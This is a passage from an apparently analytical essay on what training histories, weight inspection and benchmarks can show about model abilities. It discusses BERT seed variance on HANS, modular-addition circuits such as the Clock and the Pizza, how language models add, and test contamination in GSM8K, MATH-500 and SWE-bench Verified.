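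A complete history also includes the random seed, which determines the classifier's starting weights and the order of the examples. The hundred models differ in both. If the hardware does the arithmetic identically each time, these details determine every final weight, as the starting weights did for Networks A and B. But nobody can tell from two random orderings of 392,702 sentence pairs which one will produce the better model. The only known way to find out is to train the models and then test them or inspect their weights.

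Somebody might still find a useful pattern in the histories. For example, models might do better on HANS if the 261 contradicting pairs come late in training. An investigator could then predict a model's score from the order of its examples, without running it. But finding such a pattern would require testing many models, and the experiment was not designed to find one, because it varied the starting weights and the order of the examples together.

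Inspecting the weights is more promising. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a result by Juneja and colleagues, who located the hundred models in the loss landscape, which assigns a loss to every setting of the weights. They found that the models that did relatively well on the lexical overlap part of HANS lie in one low region, or basin, and those that failed lie in another. An investigator could therefore sort the models into two groups without using HANS, but would still have to test at least one model to learn which group was which.

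This argument concerns evidence, so a historical theorist can accept it and still say that a model's complete history gives it the ability. But as with the two guessed networks, it is Millikan's requirement about present dispositions that separates the better models from the worse ones.

### What history can predict

A model's training history can still show how likely it is to have an ability before anyone tests it. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* reports that when researchers added 30,000 HANS-style pairs to BERT's training set, enlarging it by about 8%, BERT's score on HANS rose to 100% in every category. BERT might only have learned the templates, so the researchers repeated the training with some kinds of sentence left out. BERT scored 100% on swapped subjects and objects even though the added examples contained none. But when passives were left out, it still scored 0% on pairs like the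 one about the senators and the managers. Each of these figures comes from a single training run, and the hundred-model experiment gives reason to treat such figures with caution. Even so, a rise from 0% to 100% is larger than the difference between any two of the hundred models, so the added data very probably caused it.

This kind of information affects what an evaluator can conclude from a test result. Suppose that one way of training gives 5 models in 100 an ability, and another gives it to 95 in 100. A short test passes 90% of the models that have the ability and 10% of those that lack it. A model that passes has about a 32% probability of having the ability if it was trained the first way, and over 99% if it was trained the second way. An evaluator who ignored the training history would judge both models equally likely to have the ability.

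Usually, though, an investigator could only get the figures of 5 and 95 by testing other models trained in the same way. An exception is when the architecture rules the ability out. One of the other models tested on HANS ignores word order, so it can't distinguish "The doctor visited the lawyer" from "The lawyer visited the doctor", whatever its seed or training data. An investigator could work this out without testing the model, but wouldn't need to know its history either, because the limitation is a feature of the finished model.

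Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a science of AI should study how training produces behaviour, as well as examining finished models. In a passage that Trott quotes in *How a model got its weights*, they point out that an account of a training process applies to any model the process produces, not just to one set of weights. This helps a scientist who wants general explanations. It is less useful to someone deciding whether to trust a particular model, because an account that applies equally to all hundred BERTs can't identify the good ones. Biderman and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers can routinely predict a model's loss in advance but have yet to learn how to predict its capabilities.

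### Do larger models vary less?

If repeated training runs produced nearly the same model each time, we could learn much more about each model from a coarse history of its training. Some recent studies suggest that larger language models come closer to this. Most of these studies use the models that van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) describe in *PolyPythias*. The models come in five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten training runs per size. Each run has its own random seed, which affects both the starting weights and how the text is divided into batches.

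For each model size, accuracy on multiple-choice tests was mostly similar from run to run. However, the runs often disagreed about individual questions, so two models can have the same score but get different questions right. Van der Wal and colleagues found agreement of about 0.5 at the end of training, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If two models choose each of four options equally often, a value of 0.5 means they give the same answer to about 62% of questions.

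Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared five of the ten runs at each size in more detail, using the probabilities that the models assign to possible next tokens. They measured the difference between two models' probabilities, $p$ and $p'$, by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p') = \sum_s p(s)\,\log\frac{p(s)}{p'(s)}$$

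where the sum runs over every token $s$. If one model completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" 70% of the time and "Sydney" 30% of the time, and another does so 60% and 40% of the time, the divergence is about 0.02. If the second model says "Canberra" only 10% of the time and "Sydney" 90%, it is about 1.03.

The runs' predictions went through four phases. They began alike, because an untrained model gives every token about the same probability. They soon became more alike as the models learned how common each token is. Between about step 256 and step 2,000, as the models started to use context, their predictions diverged sharply, even though all of them were improving. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest ended about as different from one another as they had begun. A grammar test showed broadly the same pattern.

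Fehlauer and colleagues also found that the runs became more alike on common words and on function words such as "the", but ended further apart on rare words than they had started. This suggests that repeated runs may differ more in their knowledge of uncommon facts than in their basic grammar. The results come from fewer than 5,000 tokens of English text, so they are only a rough guide.

Trott found a similar effect of size in the models' preferences between phrases such as "I gave him the ball" and "I gave the ball to him". These preferences converged earlier, faster and more closely across runs of larger models than across runs of smaller ones. He speculates that the larger models may be converging on the same underlying account of language. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) also found that components that direct a model's attention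 to the previous token appear earlier in larger models and become more strongly specialised.

Larger models do not always give more consistent results across training runs. Van der Wal and colleagues identified two runs out of fifty with unusually poor results, both at the largest size. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The larger model's error rate varied more, with a standard deviation of 2.24 percentage points compared with 0.80 for the smaller model. D'Amour and colleagues also used the larger size for their hundred fine-tuned models, and the HANS scores varied widely. These BERT results concern fine-tuning, whereas the studies that found convergence concern pre-training, so both sets of findings may be right.

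A detailed training record can also help identify poor runs early. Van der Wal and colleagues calculated statistics about each model's weights at many points in training, and the two poor runs departed from the usual pattern long before their scores fell. But the method could not reliably predict final performance until training was more than four-fifths complete. At the other four model sizes, where no run went badly wrong, it was poor at predicting which runs would score best.

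Nobody knows how far these trends extend to the models companies now sell, which have many more than 410 million weights. Training such a model ten times to measure the variation would be extremely expensive.

Even if repeated runs of a large model agreed closely, researchers would still have to check which answers they agreed on. The hundred BERT models gave almost the same answers on passive sentences, and nearly all of those answers were wrong. Testing a few of the models would have been enough to predict that the rest would fail too, but their agreement alone would not have shown whether they had learned the grammar or the shortcut.

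## Networks that learn modular addition: what inspecting the weights adds

The BERT models' histories looked alike, so it took testing to tell the better models from the worse ones. Evidence can also come from inside a finished network, and Harding and Sharadin allow testers to use it. Researchers have made the most progress in finding such evidence with small networks that learn modular addition, which is addition with the numbers arranged in a circle. On a clock, three hours after ten is one, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. In general, the sum of $a$ and $b$ modulo $P$ is the remainder after dividing $a + b$ by $P$.

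### A delayed jump in accuracy

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 112 and tested it on the rest. They used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight stays large only if it keeps reducing the loss.

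The network soon got every training pair right, but it remained poor at the unseen ones for thousands of epochs (passes through the training pairs). Around epoch 10,000, its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues had reported this kind of delayed generalisation in 2022, and researchers call it grokking.

### Adding by turning a dial

Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the trained network adds. Its first layer places each number on several dials. On a dial with frequency $k$, the number $t$ sits at the angle $w_k t$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/P$. A clock face is the dial with $P = 12$ and $k = 1$, where each number is 30° after the previous one. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which are the coordinates of a point on the dial.

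Call the angles of the two numbers $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$. The middle layers combine them into one angle, using the identities

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

This amounts to starting at $a$ and turning the dial through the angle for $b$. The last layer gives every candidate answer $c$ a score of

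$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(\alpha+\beta)\cos\gamma + \sin(\alpha+\beta)\sin\gamma$$

where $\gamma = w_k c$ is the candidate's own angle. The score is 1, its highest possible value, when $c$ is the right answer. The network adds up the scores from all its dials and outputs the candidate with the highest total.

For 10 + 3 on a clock face, the angles are 300° and 90°. The cosine and sine of 300° are 0.5 and −0.866, and those of 90° are 0 and 1. The identities give a cosine of 0.5 × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866 and a sine of −0.866 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These are the cosine and sine of 30°, which is one o'clock. The candidate 1 scores 1, its neighbours 12 and 2 score 0.866, and 7, directly opposite, scores −1.

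With 113 numbers on a single dial, the closest wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. On the dial with frequency 14, each number is 14/113 of a turn beyond the last, so eight steps cover 112/113 of a turn, almost returning to the start. An answer that is wrong by 8 therefore scores 0.998 on this dial, but it scores −0.990 on the dial with frequency 35. Its total across the two dials is 0.008, compared with 2 for the right answer. The network used five dials, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

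### Removing and replacing parts

A pattern in the weights might have no effect on the answers, so Nanda and colleagues also checked their explanation by altering the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores greatly increased the loss. When they removed everything except those five, the loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.7 × 10⁻⁷. The improvement is too small to matter in practice, but it means the explanation left out nothing the network needed.

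The explanation also implies that the last layer uses only ten signals from the middle layers, a cosine and a sine for each dial. The loss halved when the researchers kept only those ten signals, and rose to 5.27 when they removed only those ten. That is worse than the 4.73 a network would get by treating all 113 answers as equally likely. They also replaced 433 of the 512 units in one middle layer with simple trigonometric formulas, which raised the loss by 3% and did not change the accuracy.

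Four more networks, trained with different seeds, used the same algorithm with three or four dials each, at different frequencies. Unlike with the hundred BERT models, changing the seed affected these details but not whether the networks could add.

### What an observer could tell at each stage

Nanda and colleagues used their explanation to examine the checkpoints, the copies of the network saved during training. For each checkpoint, they calculated how well the network would do using only the five frequencies, and how well it would do on the training pairs without those frequencies. They divided training into three stages.

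| Stage | Test on seen pairs | Test on unseen pairs | Inspection of checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation (up to epoch 1,400) | Accuracy rises to 100% | Accuracy stays low | The network makes no use of the five frequencies |
| Formation of the general algorithm (1,400 to 9,400) | Stays at 100% | Stays low | The network relies on the five frequencies more and more |
| Removal of the memorised solution (9,400 to 14,000) | Stays at 100% | Jumps to nearly 100% | The remains of the memorised answers disappear |

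Someone who tested the network only on pairs seen in training would credit it with modular addition about 8,000 epochs too early. Testing it on unseen pairs would avoid that mistake, but the results would be much the same at epochs 2,000 and 9,000, although the network changed a great deal in between. Running both tests on every checkpoint would show when accuracy on unseen pairs jumped, but the observer would have to inspect the weights to see what led up to the jump.

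Even then, nobody could have made these particular measurements during training, because the researchers learned from the finished network which five frequencies mattered. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of AI models, notes that researchers typically derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues got broadly similar results by trying all 56 possible frequencies and taking the one whose removal did the most harm. But an observer would only think of doing that after discovering that such networks add with dials. The researchers also had no way to predict when the jump would come.

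It is hard to say whether the network could add at epoch 9,000. It failed on unseen pairs, so a simple behavioural account implies that it couldn't. Harding and Sharadin would look for conditions under which it succeeds, but its input is just two numbers and an equals sign, so there are no prompts to vary. Removing the leftover memorised answers would help, but Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its weights, so this would arguably produce a different model. Their practical substitute is a little further training. Another thousand epochs or so on the same pairs would have been enough, but their account doesn't determine whether that counts as a little.

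### Why training kept the general algorithm

The loss measured only the network's answers to the 3,830 training pairs, so training never rewarded it for getting an unseen pair right. By epoch 1,400, the network had reached a very low training loss by memorising answers. Nanda and colleagues think the general algorithm then replaced memorisation because it gives the same answers with smaller weights, which weight decay favours. When they trained without weight decay or any substitute for it, the network never generalised. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a similar explanation by Varma and colleagues, in which a memorising circuit competes with a more efficient general one. From this theory, they correctly predicted that a network can also lose its general solution or acquire only part of one.

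The amount of training data also mattered. Networks that saw at least 60% of the pairs generalised immediately, while those that saw 10% or 20% had still not generalised after 40,000 epochs. A coarse training history is therefore much more informative here than it was for the BERT models. An investigator who knew the share of pairs and whether the developer used weight decay could make a good guess at whether such a network can add. But that guess would also rely on what was learned from testing other networks.

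Training strengthened both the stored answers and the general algorithm because both produced correct sums on the same pairs, which poses a problem for a historical account. If that is enough to give the algorithm the selected function of adding, the stored answers seem to have that function too. A historical theorist could reply that the stored answer to one pair never helped with any other, whereas the algorithm helped with all of them. This difference in how training shaped the two mechanisms would justify giving them different functions, but the researchers could describe it only after they had found the algorithm.

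### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that networks with similar training can add in different ways. They trained networks to add modulo 59 on a random 80% of the 3,481 pairs and tested them on the rest. (A network that memorised the training pairs and ignored the order of the numbers would already get about 80% of the unseen pairs right, because it would have seen 3 + 10 if not 10 + 3. The test therefore had to demand more than that, and the researchers kept only networks that scored 100%.)

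Zhong and colleagues gave the name "Clock" to the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had discovered. It involves multiplying the coordinates of the two numbers, which a transformer can do using attention, the part of the network that controls how much each input contributes. When they fixed the attention so that both numbers always contributed equally, the network learned a different algorithm, which they called the "Pizza".

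The Pizza algorithm averages the two points on the dial instead of adding their angles. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and the midpoint of 10 and 6 lies in the direction of 8, directly opposite. Both pairs add up to 4 modulo 12, and both midpoints are on the line through 2 and 8. Every possible answer has its own line through the centre, so the network can find the sum by working out which line the midpoint is closest to, like finding which slice of a pizza it is in. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) explains that finding the midpoint takes only addition, whereas adding the angles takes multiplication.

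The method breaks down for numbers on opposite sides of the dial. The midpoint of 11 and 5 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 12 and 6, although the sums are 4 and 6. The formula for the score reflects this weakness:

$$|\cos(w_k(a-b)/2)|\,\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first is 1 when the two numbers are equal and 0 when they are opposite. With 59 numbers, no pair is exactly opposite, but some come close. Using several dials compensates for this, since numbers that are nearly opposite on one dial usually aren't on another. When Zhong and colleagues left the network with only one dial, it got 32.8% of sums right and failed completely at certain differences between the numbers. A Clock network with one dial showed no such dependence on the difference.

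Small changes in design affected whether networks learned the Clock or the Pizza. Networks with stronger attention tended to learn the Clock, and wider networks needed more attention to do so. But design did not fully determine which method a network learned. After several tries, the researchers obtained a Pizza network from a wide transformer with normal attention. In another run, a Pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and gradually disappeared, so a trained network may use a different method from the one it first learned.

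### One ability or two?

A Clock network and a Pizza network that both score 100% give the same answer to all 3,481 pairs, so on a behavioural account they have the same ability. The tests that distinguish them use the scores for the candidate answers, or how those scores respond to small changes inside the network, rather than the answers. If an ability had to survive damage, the two networks would differ, because losing a few dials would first affect the Pizza network's answers for pairs of nearly opposite numbers. But damaging a network changes its weights, and so changes the model that Harding and Sharadin are assessing.

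A historical account also seems to imply that there is one ability. Training strengthened both mechanisms because they produced correct sums. On Millikan's account, swimmers who use different strokes can have the same ability, and the Clock and the Pizza plausibly differ in the same way. As with the table of sums, the method matters only if the description of the ability specifies a method.

Even the number of methods depends on how one describes them. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of a single strategy. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us sometimes identify a number from its remainders. If a sum modulo 12 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 4, it must be 7, the only number from 0 to 11 with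 both remainders. A prime such as 59 has no smaller factors to use in this way, so the networks rely on approximate clues. Each unit responds to a group of numbers that lie close together on one of the dials, and only the right answer fits well with the clues from all the units. McCracken and colleagues report that this description fits every type of network they trained, with one to four layers. They compare the Clock and the Pizza to two programs that run the same search but store their data differently.

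Their proposal may also cover networks that the other two explanations leave out. Only about 34% of the successful one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained arranged the numbers in clear circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. The rest used arrangements such as lines and more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later work. Agreement among several well-studied networks is therefore weak evidence that others work in the same way. McCracken and colleagues recount how two teams reached different explanations of networks trained under identical conditions on a related task, combining permutations. One team thought that the networks used a generalised form of the Clock, and the other found circuits based on groups of permutations.

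### How language models add

Language models learn to add from general text, along with everything else. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested three of them on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

All three models represent numbers on dials that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, together with a straight line that tracks size. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this combination a helix. On the dial that repeats every 10, 23 and 34 are at 3 and 4, and their sum is at 7. On the dial that repeats every 100, the sum is at 57. The researchers conclude that the models use a form of the Clock algorithm to combine the helices for 23 and 34 into the one for 57.

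To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers gave it a sum with a different first number and replaced its internal state for that number with the helix fitted for the original one. This raised the score of the original answer by 7.21 on average at the most effective layer, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the actual state. When they removed the helix, the model did about as badly as when they removed the whole state for that number.

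These results are good evidence that the helix matters, but the explanation has gaps. Kantamneni and Tegmark identified the layers that produce the helix for the sum, but could not isolate the calculation itself. They suspect that the models use the trigonometric identities, and they accept that the Clock may be only one of several methods. The helix for the sum also had less influence on the answers of Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models, than on those of the other two. The replacement experiments used only sums that the model got right, so they help to explain correct answers but not the fifth of sums that GPT-J got wrong.

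Other researchers describe addition in language models differently. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues argue that models use a "bag of heuristics", in which individual units promote answers in a certain range or with a certain digit pattern. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), where "modular" refers to separate modules and not to remainders, reports a separate circuit for each digit position, again with support from interventions. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. One reader's review of the paper describes components that act like entries in a lookup table, such as one that responds to numbers ending in 6 and 9 and promotes answers ending in 5.

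These descriptions may be more compatible than they look. A unit that responds whenever a sum ends in 5 follows a digit rule, but it also responds to one position on the dial that repeats every ten. A digit rule need not be the kind of shortcut that counts against attributing an ability, because it can hold on any test. For example, a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 always ends in 5. Children learn a hundred such facts about pairs of digits and then use them to add numbers of any length. A model that combines enough of these rules can add, even if no single part of it contains an algorithm for addition. A tester would have to use new sums to check whether the model has enough rules.

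The disagreement is still not settled. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) found that replacing a model's internal state for one of the numbers with the state from another sum made the original answer less likely. Even so, the paper describes a unified understanding of how language models do arithmetic as an open problem. The models in these studies are also much weaker than the ones companies now sell. Anthropic acknowledges in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* that its developers don't understand how models do most of what they do.

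Redundancy makes interventions harder to interpret. The Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues studied most closely had six dials, and removing three of them only lowered its accuracy from 100% to 99.7%. Those three were still clearly visible in the weights, and on their own they gave 16.7% of the right answers. Someone who only inspected the weights might think these dials were important, while someone who only tested the effect of removing them might think they did nothing. In GPT-J, 1% of the units in the layers that contribute most to addition were enough for 80% of the prompts when the researchers set all the others to their average values. The other 99% may still play a part in addition, since some of them may do the same work as the units that remained.

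Inspecting the weights was most successful on a network small enough to test exhaustively, where testers needed it least. They can run all 12,769 sums modulo 113 through such a network and see exactly which ones it gets right, without knowing how it computes them. A language model can be given far too many sums to test them all, so an explanation of its internals would be more useful, but the existing explanations are less complete. Nanda and colleagues also knew exactly which pairs their network had seen. Without that list, they could not have told its memorised answers from new ones by testing it, and the makers of language models rarely publish anything comparable.

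## Mathematics tests already in the training data

Knowing what was in the training data didn't help to pick out the better BERT models, but it can matter when the data included the test answers. A model that correctly answers all 500 questions on a new mathematics test can almost certainly do the mathematics. If it had stored the answers during training, the same score would be no evidence either way.

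The cause-and-effect questions that GPT-4 had mostly memorised come from a public dataset, the Tübingen cause-effect pairs. It lists 108 pairs of quantities, such as altitude and temperature, and the task is to say which one affects the other. *Causal Parrots* (2023) argues that a language model's high accuracy on these pairs does not show that it can infer causes, especially if it sees only the names of the quantities and not the measurements. The paper also notes that the dataset's makers don't guarantee that every answer is right. Where the answer key is wrong, a model that has memorised it will score better than one that reasons well.

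### A new copy of an old test

GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems, came out in 2021, so any later model may have seen it in training. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) examines how much this inflated scores, using GSM1k, a new test of the same kind written by people. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote an original one that needed about as many steps, without help from a language model. A second person then solved the new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded it if the two answers differed. A further quality check left 1,375 of the 2,108 problems. The researchers kept 1,205 of these so that the answers would be about as large as those in GSM8K, because models tend to do worse with larger numbers.

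The GSM1k problems don't seem to be harder than the GSM8K problems, so difficulty probably doesn't explain a lower score on GSM1k. People who saw four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely more often than by guessing (20%). In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems, compared with 4.1 GSM8K problems.

Zhang and colleagues tested more than 60 models, all of them now old. The table shows some of the results.

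| Model | Score on GSM8K | Score on GSM1k | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | −8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6% | 75.4% | −7.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | −6.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024) | 89.7% | 89.2% | −0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | −0.2 |
| GPT-4 | 91.1% | 92.3% | +1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | +2.2 |

On tests of this length, the scores of a model that gets about half the problems right could easily differ by up to four points between the two tests by chance. Of the changes for the seven models in the table, only the three largest drops are too big to explain this way. Nearly all the models in the Phi and Mistral families also did worse on the new problems, which is hard to explain by chance. The leading models of the time did about equally well on both tests.

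Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the models that dropped most were the ones that remembered GSM8K best. A model usually gives a higher probability to text that it saw in training, so for each model they calculated the average log-probability per character of the GSM8K test problems,

$$\frac{1}{c}\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

where $x_i$ is a token, $x_{<i}$ is the text before it and $c$ is the number of characters. The rank correlation between this measure and the drop in score was 0.36. Models that found the old problems more probable tended to drop more, then, but there were many exceptions.

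Math-Shepherd scored 7.2 points lower on the new problems than on the old ones, although it assigned the old ones a fairly low probability. A second model graded its working during training, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that information about the right solutions leaked through this grader. The Llemma models' training data included a few GSM8K problems, yet their scores hardly dropped. Developers can also inflate a score without any leak, by training on similar problems or by keeping whichever saved copy of a model does best on the test.

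### Higher scores from random rewards

A dispute in 2025 concerned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the model further by reinforcement learning and measured its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, on which it had scored 49.4% before this training. They repeated the training with different rules for which answers to reward.

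| Answers that earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the model gave most often in 64 earlier attempts | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the model had often given | 24.1 |
| Any answer, half the time, at random | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Rewarding Qwen's answers at random produced almost three-quarters of the gain from rewarding correct ones. Models from two other families, Llama and OLMo, gained little from random or wrong rewards and sometimes got worse. Qwen gained much less on AIME 2025, a competition whose problems appeared after Qwen's training data were collected. The rules that didn't use correct answers changed its score there by −0.4 to 4.5 points. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points.

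The training algorithm samples several answers to each question, then makes the tokens in answers with above-average rewards more likely and the tokens in the others less likely. If the rewards are random, these changes should cancel out over time and have no consistent effect. Shao and colleagues think they don't quite cancel because of clipping, a rule that limits how far each token's probability can move in one round of updates.

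*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a limit of 20%, so that a token with a probability of 0.5 can move between 0.4 and 0.6. Under random rewards, clipping on average pushes the probability down when it is above that range and up when it is below. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the upward push can apply. Training therefore tends to make likely tokens even more likely. When Shao and colleagues removed the clipping, scores rose in some runs and fell in others.

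Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They argue that clipping makes a model's answers less varied but gives it no useful signal to learn from, and that less variety does not guarantee better scores. They also mention experiments by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards did not consistently help and sometimes did harm.

### Memory, habit or a poor starting score

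If training made Qwen's likely tokens likelier, the higher score must have come from something the model already tended to do. Shao and colleagues point to its habit of writing Python code while working on a problem, even though it could not run the code. Before the extra training, 65% of its answers to MATH-500 included code, and those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share with code to 95.6%. Making the model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" gave part of the benefit without any extra training, raising its score from 49.4% to 64.4%.

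The habit of using Python in answers doesn't explain the whole gain. When Shao and colleagues withheld rewards from any answer that contained Python, rewarding the required format no longer helped, but rewarding wrong answers still raised the MATH-500 score as much as before.

Wu and colleagues think the main explanation is memory. They gave Qwen the first part of each MATH-500 problem and asked it to continue. For example, after "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", it wrote the rest of the question, which asks when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and gave the right answer, 7. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. The figures for a Llama model of similar size were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a test released after Qwen, neither model completed any problem word for word, and Qwen answered only 2% correctly.

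These results leave little doubt that Qwen had seen much of MATH-500. Nobody could work out the second half of so many problems from the first. But the results don't show that random rewards raised its score by bringing out those memories, so Wu and colleagues also repeated the training on problems that Qwen couldn't have seen. A program generated arithmetic expressions with up to 20 steps from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. Because the answers often had many decimal places, they gave partial credit for being close:

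$$r = 1 - 0.5\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

where $a$ is the model's answer, $b$ is the right one and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. An answer of 57.5 instead of 57 would earn about 0.75.

On these problems, only rewards based on the right answer led to steady improvement. Random and wrong rewards had small, unstable effects, and rewarding the worst answers quickly made the model worse. Wu and colleagues conclude that the gains on MATH-500 came from memory rather than strong mathematical ability.

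The experiment does not support a conclusion this strong. GSM1k was designed to match GSM8K, but long strings of arithmetic are very different from competition problems. A habit that helps with one may not help with the other, so the gains could have disappeared even if they did not depend on memory. A better comparison would use new competition problems as hard as those in MATH-500.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that training Qwen with spurious rewards improved its accuracy on LiveMathBench only marginally. Qwen improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random, which suggests that the training improved the format of its answers or brought out an existing ability. The much larger gains on MATH-500 seem to require familiar questions.

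Yan and colleagues also looked for memory inside the model. During training with wrong rewards, the answers to MATH-500 became more predictable to Qwen, while the full text of the problems and answers became less predictable. This did not happen with Llama or OLMo. They located the retrieval of answers in a few middle layers, and report that they could strengthen or weaken it by scaling the activity of particular units there. But for these tests they treated a question as leaked if Qwen got it wrong before the training and right afterwards. This would include questions Qwen got right because it had started to use Python or to write its answers in the proper format. The experiments are therefore better evidence of where the change took place than of whether it was a change in memory.

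Part of the gain may not have been real improvement. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven papers on reinforcement learning, including that of Shao and colleagues, with the scores that Qwen's developers and others had reported for the same models. In most of the papers, the starting scores were much too low, and in quite a few, the trained model did worse than the untrained model had done in a proper test. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen did much worse when they put each question into the standard chat format, which it had not learned in pre-training. Shao and colleagues found that adding meaningless placeholder text to the prompt could raise Qwen's score considerably.

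In Harding and Sharadin's terms, the first test of Qwen used poor background conditions. If a different prompt would have produced the same score as the training did, the training only made the model easier to test.

The explanations can also overlap. Qwen may have learned to write Python from web pages that solved these same problems in Python, in which case prompting it to use Python would also help it remember the solutions. Changing the numbers in a problem helps to separate the two explanations, since a stored answer would then be wrong. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen still tended to get familiar problems right with different numbers, so it hadn't merely stored the answers. But when they retold a problem as a different story, Qwen stopped using Python. The evidence best fits a mixture of remembered answers and methods that Qwen could apply more easily to familiar wording.

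The dispute continues. Chen and colleagues report that random rewards also improved some Llama models and a model called QwQ, so they argue that contamination can't be the full explanation. Yan and colleagues found the same signs of contamination in the newer Qwen3-8B.

### What a reward record can't show

Qwen's score rose by 29.1 points when it was trained with rewards for correct answers, and by 21.4 points when the rewards were random and contained no information about mathematics. Someone who had seen only the first result might reasonably have concluded that the training had taught Qwen mathematics. In a version of their paper revised in February 2026, Shao and colleagues say that such gains do not reflect real improvements in capability. They recommend that researchers who propose a new training method also run it with spurious rewards as a control.

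This is awkward for a historical account that relies on the record of rewards. When the rewards were random, a correct answer was no more likely to earn one than a wrong answer, so the correctness of answers can't explain what this stage of training strengthened. In Sober's terms, there was selection of correct answers but only selection for probable ones. A historical theorist can still say that Qwen acquired its mathematical ability in pre-training, when predicting worked solutions may have rewarded getting the steps right. But then the relevant history is in the pre-training text, a huge body that outsiders can't inspect, rather than in the rewards from reinforcement learning.

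Correct rewards can do more than random ones. After training with correct rewards, Qwen's average score on the generated arithmetic problems was higher than its best of 16 attempts before training. Correct rewards also changed its answers to MATH-500 more than random rewards did, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign that the model had found new ways to solve the problems.

### Coding tests in 2026

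Contamination is also a problem for tests of newer and much more capable models. SWE-bench Verified, a leading test of programming ability, consists of 500 tasks based on real problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The model reads a report and the unfixed code, then has to write a fix that passes a set of hidden checks. The projects' own fixes and the discussions that led to them are public.

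OpenAI created this version of the test in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. The first is that many of the hidden checks are faulty. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4%). Some checks required a specific function name that the report didn't mention. If no model could legitimately pass any of the 82, the highest legitimate score on the whole test would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

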